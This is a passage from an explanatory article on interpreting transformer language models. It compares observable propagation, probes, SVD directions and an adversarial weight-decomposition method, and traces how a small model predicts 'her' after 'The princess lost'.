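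We can therefore ignore layer normalisation if we only want the direction of f. It does affect the length of f, because the same feature has a smaller effect when the rest of the residual stream is longer. To compare norms between heads, Dunefsky and Cohan have to estimate the typical length of each head's input.

### Comparison with probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, for example to tell men's names from women's. Dunefsky and Cohan compared their method, observable propagation, with probes on subject pronouns, programming languages and political parties, and found that it did better when there were few labelled examples.

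For pronouns, we should expect observable propagation to have an advantage over a classifier trained on a few examples. With 20 names and 2,048 dimensions, many different boundaries separate the names perfectly, and most of them will fail on new names. Observable propagation computes its vector from the head's weights, so it doesn't require choosing among these boundaries. The advantage should shrink as the number of examples grows, and the paper claims it only for small datasets.

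A probe finds information that is present in the residual stream, though the model may not use it. A feature vector instead identifies what would affect the output if a head attended to it, and that information may never be present. Agreement between the two methods would be better evidence than either alone.

### Fixed attention and approximated MLPs

The formula for f treats attention weights as constants, so if changing Mary to David also changes where a head attends, f doesn't capture that part of the effect. It also can't explain why a head attends to the name, and the post describes this as the method's biggest limitation.

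MLPs need a cruder approximation. The same small change may affect an MLP's output strongly for one input and hardly at all for another, so the MLP's feature vector depends on where we measure it. The post takes one example that favours "she" and one that favours "he", and finds a point on the line between them where the MLP favours neither. It calculates the gradient there because the MLP's response may already have levelled off at either end.

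In preliminary experiments, the resulting MLP vectors for subject and object pronouns had a cosine similarity of about 0.60, barely above the 0.57 before any processing. The MLPs may treat the two tasks differently, or a single linear approximation may be too simple to reveal what the tasks have in common. The evidence for shared gender directions in GPT-Neo is therefore much stronger for its attention heads than for its MLPs.

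## Learned parts that cross head boundaries

With the SVD, a head's directions are selected by how strongly the head amplifies them, and with observable propagation, a direction is selected by the output we want to explain. Directions can also be learned. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a small language model's weight matrices into rank-one parts, trained so that the model needs only a few of them at any one token. One of their case studies uses this method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to trace how the model completes "The princess lost" with "her".

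### Parts that the model can do without

For an input x, a decomposed matrix W gives

xW = Σ_c (x·r_c) w_c + xΔ

Like a singular direction, each part c has a reading direction r_c and a writing direction w_c, and its activation is x·r_c. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps Δ small.

A second neural network estimates which parts the model needs at each token by giving every part a number g from 0 to 1, called its causal importance. Removing a part with g = 0 should leave the model's prediction unchanged, while a part with g = 1 has to stay. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), which uses the same measure, warns that such removals are "not truly causal" because of interactions within the model.

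Training multiplies each part by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)z

where z is between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always has a mask of 1, while a part with g = 0 can have any mask from 0 (removed) to 1 (left in). VPD sets z in two ways. One is to draw it at random. The other is to use an adversary, a search that follows the gradient towards the values that damage the prediction most. Training adjusts the parts and their importances to keep the prediction close to the original model's in both cases. It also pushes importances towards zero, and it penalizes one part that is important on half of all tokens more than two parts that are each important on a quarter.

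Testing many combinations matters because parts can cancel. Suppose one part raises the logit of "her" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that only removed them together would classify both as irrelevant. Removing just one shifts the logit by 5, so VPD has to treat both as important.

The same requirement discourages spurious parts. A decomposition could have separate parts for "princess", "queen" and "Mary", each writing the model's whole "female" vector and each marked as important only on its own word. Keeping only the important part would give the right output, but the vectors for these words probably overlap, so the other two parts would also respond if left in, making the total too large. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times that of their main run, VPD always used between 6,500 and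 7,000 parts.

### Differences from the SVD

| | SVD of an OV matrix | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| What it splits | The product of one head's value and output matrices | A layer's value matrix and output matrix separately, with all heads together |
| Number of parts | At most the rank of the matrix | Set in advance, and can exceed the rank |
| Angles between parts | All perpendicular | Any |
| What determines the parts | The size of the head's output | The effect on the model's predictions |
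| Text needed | None | A large training set |
| Result of a second run | The same directions, apart from signs | Partly different parts |

The angles matter for a head like the earlier one, whose "he" and "she" vectors overlap. Every name activated both of that head's singular directions, so neither could be removed on any prompt. VPD could return the "he" and "she" vectors themselves, so that a man's name would need only one part and a woman's name only the other, which the training rewards.

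This freedom makes the result less repeatable. Bushnaq and colleagues compared runs with different random seeds by matching each part to its closest counterpart. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for reading directions, 0.48 for writing directions and 0.28 for whole parts, compared with 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01 before training. They suspect that many decompositions may be equally faithful to the model. The part numbers below therefore apply only to one run, and another run might divide the same computation differently.

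Learning the parts doesn't solve the sign problem either. Some parts seemed to have two unrelated functions, one when their activation was positive and the other when it was negative.

The method is also computationally demanding. Judging by its published dimensions, the network that estimates importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

### Gender and pronouns in "The princess lost"

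That model has 67 million parameters and four layers with six heads each. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on part of The Pile. VPD split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 of these are needed per token.

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find which parts contribute to this prediction, the researchers froze the parts and trained new importances for this prompt alone, requiring only that "her" remain likely after "lost". This left 150 parts. The researchers then used gradients to estimate how strongly each part directly affects each later one.

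The two largest direct contributions to "her" come from separate pathways. The table shows each pathway from its start to the output, with layers numbered from zero.

| Part | Token | What activates it | What its output does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, first MLP matrix, part 327 | princess | The vector for "princess" | Activates part 3473 |
| Layer 0, second MLP matrix, part 3473 | princess | Women's names and text about women, but also other contexts, perhaps scientific ones | Activates value part 676 |
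| Layer 3, value matrix, part 676 | princess | The output of part 3473 | Supplies the signal that attention moves to "lost" |
| Layer 3, output matrix, part 281 | lost | The signal from value part 676 | Raises "her" |
| Layer 2, first MLP matrix, part 401 | lost | Mainly verbs | Activates part 773 |
| Layer 2, second MLP matrix, part 773 | lost | The output of part 401 | Raises "her" |

The first four parts supply the gender information. Value part 676 reads from the residual stream at "princess" and output part 281 writes to it at "lost", so together they act as a gendered OV direction. The attention between the two words doesn't seem to depend on gender. The key and query parts are important on almost every token, so "lost" apparently attends to "princess" just because it is the previous word.

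The last two parts predict that a pronoun will follow. They act only at "lost", in an MLP, after parts in layer 0 have responded to the verb. Part 401 is sensitive to how a word is used. In "I'd like to do something like this", it is important on "do" and the first "like", but not on the second "like", which isn't a verb.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe this pathway as raising object pronouns. That description seems too narrow, because the same parts appear in their analysis of "The prince lost his crown", where "his" is a possessive.

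The best evidence that gender and pronoun prediction are separate comes from removing output part 281 from the full model. The top prediction then changes from "her" to "his", which is still a possessive pronoun but has the wrong gender.

### What the removal tests show

The researchers tested whether the selected parts were enough to produce the pronoun. They also repeated the selection without the adversary, which left only the six parts in the table above. For comparison, they analyzed "The prince lost", after which the full model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. The table gives the probability of the correct pronoun in each test.

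| Parts kept | All others removed | Others removed by random amounts | Others removed by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 parts, "her" | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 parts, "her" | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 160 parts, "his" | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The best comparison for 0.443 is the full model's 0.586, not 1.000. The adversary can always leave every part in, which restores the full model almost exactly, so even a perfect set of parts couldn't score much above 0.586 in this test. The drop from 0.586 to 0.443 is a decrease of about 0.6 in the log-odds of "her".

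Bushnaq and colleagues concede that the 150 parts don't capture all of the relevant computation. The adversary can still make "her" less likely by removing the right combination of parts classed as unimportant. Its search took only four steps, and a longer one might do more damage. On ordinary text, the KL divergence between the decomposed model and the original rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of searching to 40.2 after 320.

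Part of the drop may come from the adversary selectively removing unused parts whose effects normally cancel, rather than from a missing mechanism. Suppose 1,000 unused parts each change the logit of "her" by 0.01, half of them upwards and half downwards. An adversary that removes only the half that raise "her" lowers its logit by 5. The researchers limit this problem in their general evaluation by making the adversary choose one set of removals for a whole batch of texts. A test on a single prompt lacks this safeguard, so we can't tell how much of the drop arises this way.

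The score of 1.000 is further from the full model's 0.586 than 0.443 is, and it puts the log-odds of "her" more than 7 above the full model's. The discarded parts must normally lower the probability of "her", presumably by supporting other continuations such as "the". The score overshoots because the selection rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the full model. The 150 parts can therefore explain how the model arrives at "her", but not why it gives "her" a probability of only 59%.

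The six-part version passes both of the easier tests, and the same six parts also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But in the adversarial test, "her" drops to almost nothing because the six parts don't suppress the pathways that lead to other words. Selecting parts with random removals alone left 14 parts, which failed the adversarial test just as badly.

Bushnaq and colleagues think the same weakness probably affects much of the earlier work that used learned masks to find circuits. The masks that Ahmad and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small could have this weakness too, because their 86% match with the full model was measured in only one setting, with every direction at its learned mask value. That result doesn't show what would happen if some of the masked-out directions received the real prompt's input while others kept the control's. An adversarial search for the worst such mixture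 would be a much stricter test of whether the roughly 1,180 active directions are enough.

### "His" as the default

Of the 150 parts selected for "The princess lost", 95 are also selected at the same position for "The prince lost". These shared parts include the pathway that predicts a pronoun, but not the parts that carry "female" from "princess" to "lost".

Selecting parts for "his" without the adversary again leaves six parts. Two are verb parts at "lost". The other four form a path that starts at "prince" and goes through two parts in the layer 0 MLP, then value part 1010 and output part 776 in layer 3. These four are less specific to gender than their feminine equivalents, because they are active in both masculine and feminine contexts, though more often in masculine ones. With only these six parts, the model predicted "his" after "The princess lost".

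The researchers take this as a sign that the model predicts masculine pronouns unless something contradicts them. The six-part test is weak support, because they chose those parts for producing "his" and left out the parts that carry "female". Removing only output part 281 from the full model is better evidence, because the model then switched to "his".

Jumelet and colleagues found a similar default in an LSTM, so the idea has some support from two quite different kinds of network. A neutral prompt such as "The person lost" would test it more directly. If masculine is the default, value part 1010 should be active at "person" and value part 676 should not.

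### One signal, several heads

VPD decomposes a layer's value matrix with all its heads side by side. The 768 numbers that a value part writes belong to six heads, 128 to each, and an output part reads from all six. The signal that passes from value part 676 to output part 281 is therefore

a Σ_h α_h (w_h·r_h)

Here a is the value part's activation at "princess", and α_h is head h's attention from "lost" to "princess". The vector w_h is head h's section of the value part's writing direction, and r_h is the matching section of the output part's reading direction.

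Suppose a is 1 and only two heads contribute. One has an attention weight of 0.6 and a dot product of 5, so it supplies 3.0. The other has an attention weight of 0.3 and a dot product of 4, so it supplies 1.2. Both heads read the same information and write it in the same direction, but neither patching them one at a time nor taking the SVD of each would reveal a single mechanism. Patching would suggest one important gender head and one minor one. The SVDs would produce two separately numbered directions, which might look different if each head mixed the signal with other information.

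Parts that span heads seem to be common in this model. Bushnaq and colleagues looked most closely at layer 1, where no query or key part has all its weight in one head, and the value and output parts are similarly spread out. They consider this weak evidence because a part can have weight in a head without doing anything useful there. The parts also don't have to be perpendicular, so the weights of two parts could cancel within a head.

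Stronger evidence comes from removing one query part, which greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. But another query part, which responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", has most of its weight in one head, some in a second and almost none in the other four.

The gender parts are in layer 3, so the results from layer 1 don't establish that they span heads too. Measuring α_h (w_h·r_h) for each of the six heads would show whether they do. If one head supplied nearly all of the signal, we could describe gender in this model head by head. If several heads shared it, a list of gendered heads would count one mechanism several times.

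The same could be true of some gendered directions in GPT-2 Small. L11.H7 and L11.H8 are in the same layer, so a single pair of value and output parts could cover both. No single part can cover both L9.H7 and L10.H9, which are in different layers, because each part belongs to one weight matrix. VPD can group parts from different matrices into larger components, but Bushnaq and colleagues rarely did this because most parts were interpretable without it.

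### From "princess" to Mary

The case study covers one small model and three almost identical prompts. These prompts are easier than the tag questions because "princess" comes immediately before "lost", so a head that always attends to the previous word will pick up the gender. In "So Mary is a very good athlete, isn't", the name is much further back, and the model has to find it or pass its gender along in several steps. "Princess" is also gendered by definition, and Veloso and Schütze's results suggest that models may process names partly with separate components.

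The decomposition is approximate. When run with only the parts that have some importance at each token, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. The pathways also depend on gradients, which measure sensitivity to small changes on one prompt. Gradients tend to underestimate effects that pass through a head whose attention is already almost entirely on one token.

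Researchers have applied a predecessor of VPD to a single layer of GPT-2 Small, so a comparison with the singular directions seems feasible. It would require decomposing layers 9 to 11 and finding the parts that matter for the tag questions. If a value part read along nearly the same direction as L10.H9.SV0, and an output part wrote along nearly the same direction as L10.H9.SV0 does, that would be good evidence that the direction is a real unit of the model, because SVD and VPD choose directions by very different criteria. If VPD instead divided L10.H9.SV0 among several parts, or merged it with L10.H9.SV1, the SVD's division of the head would look much more arbitrary.
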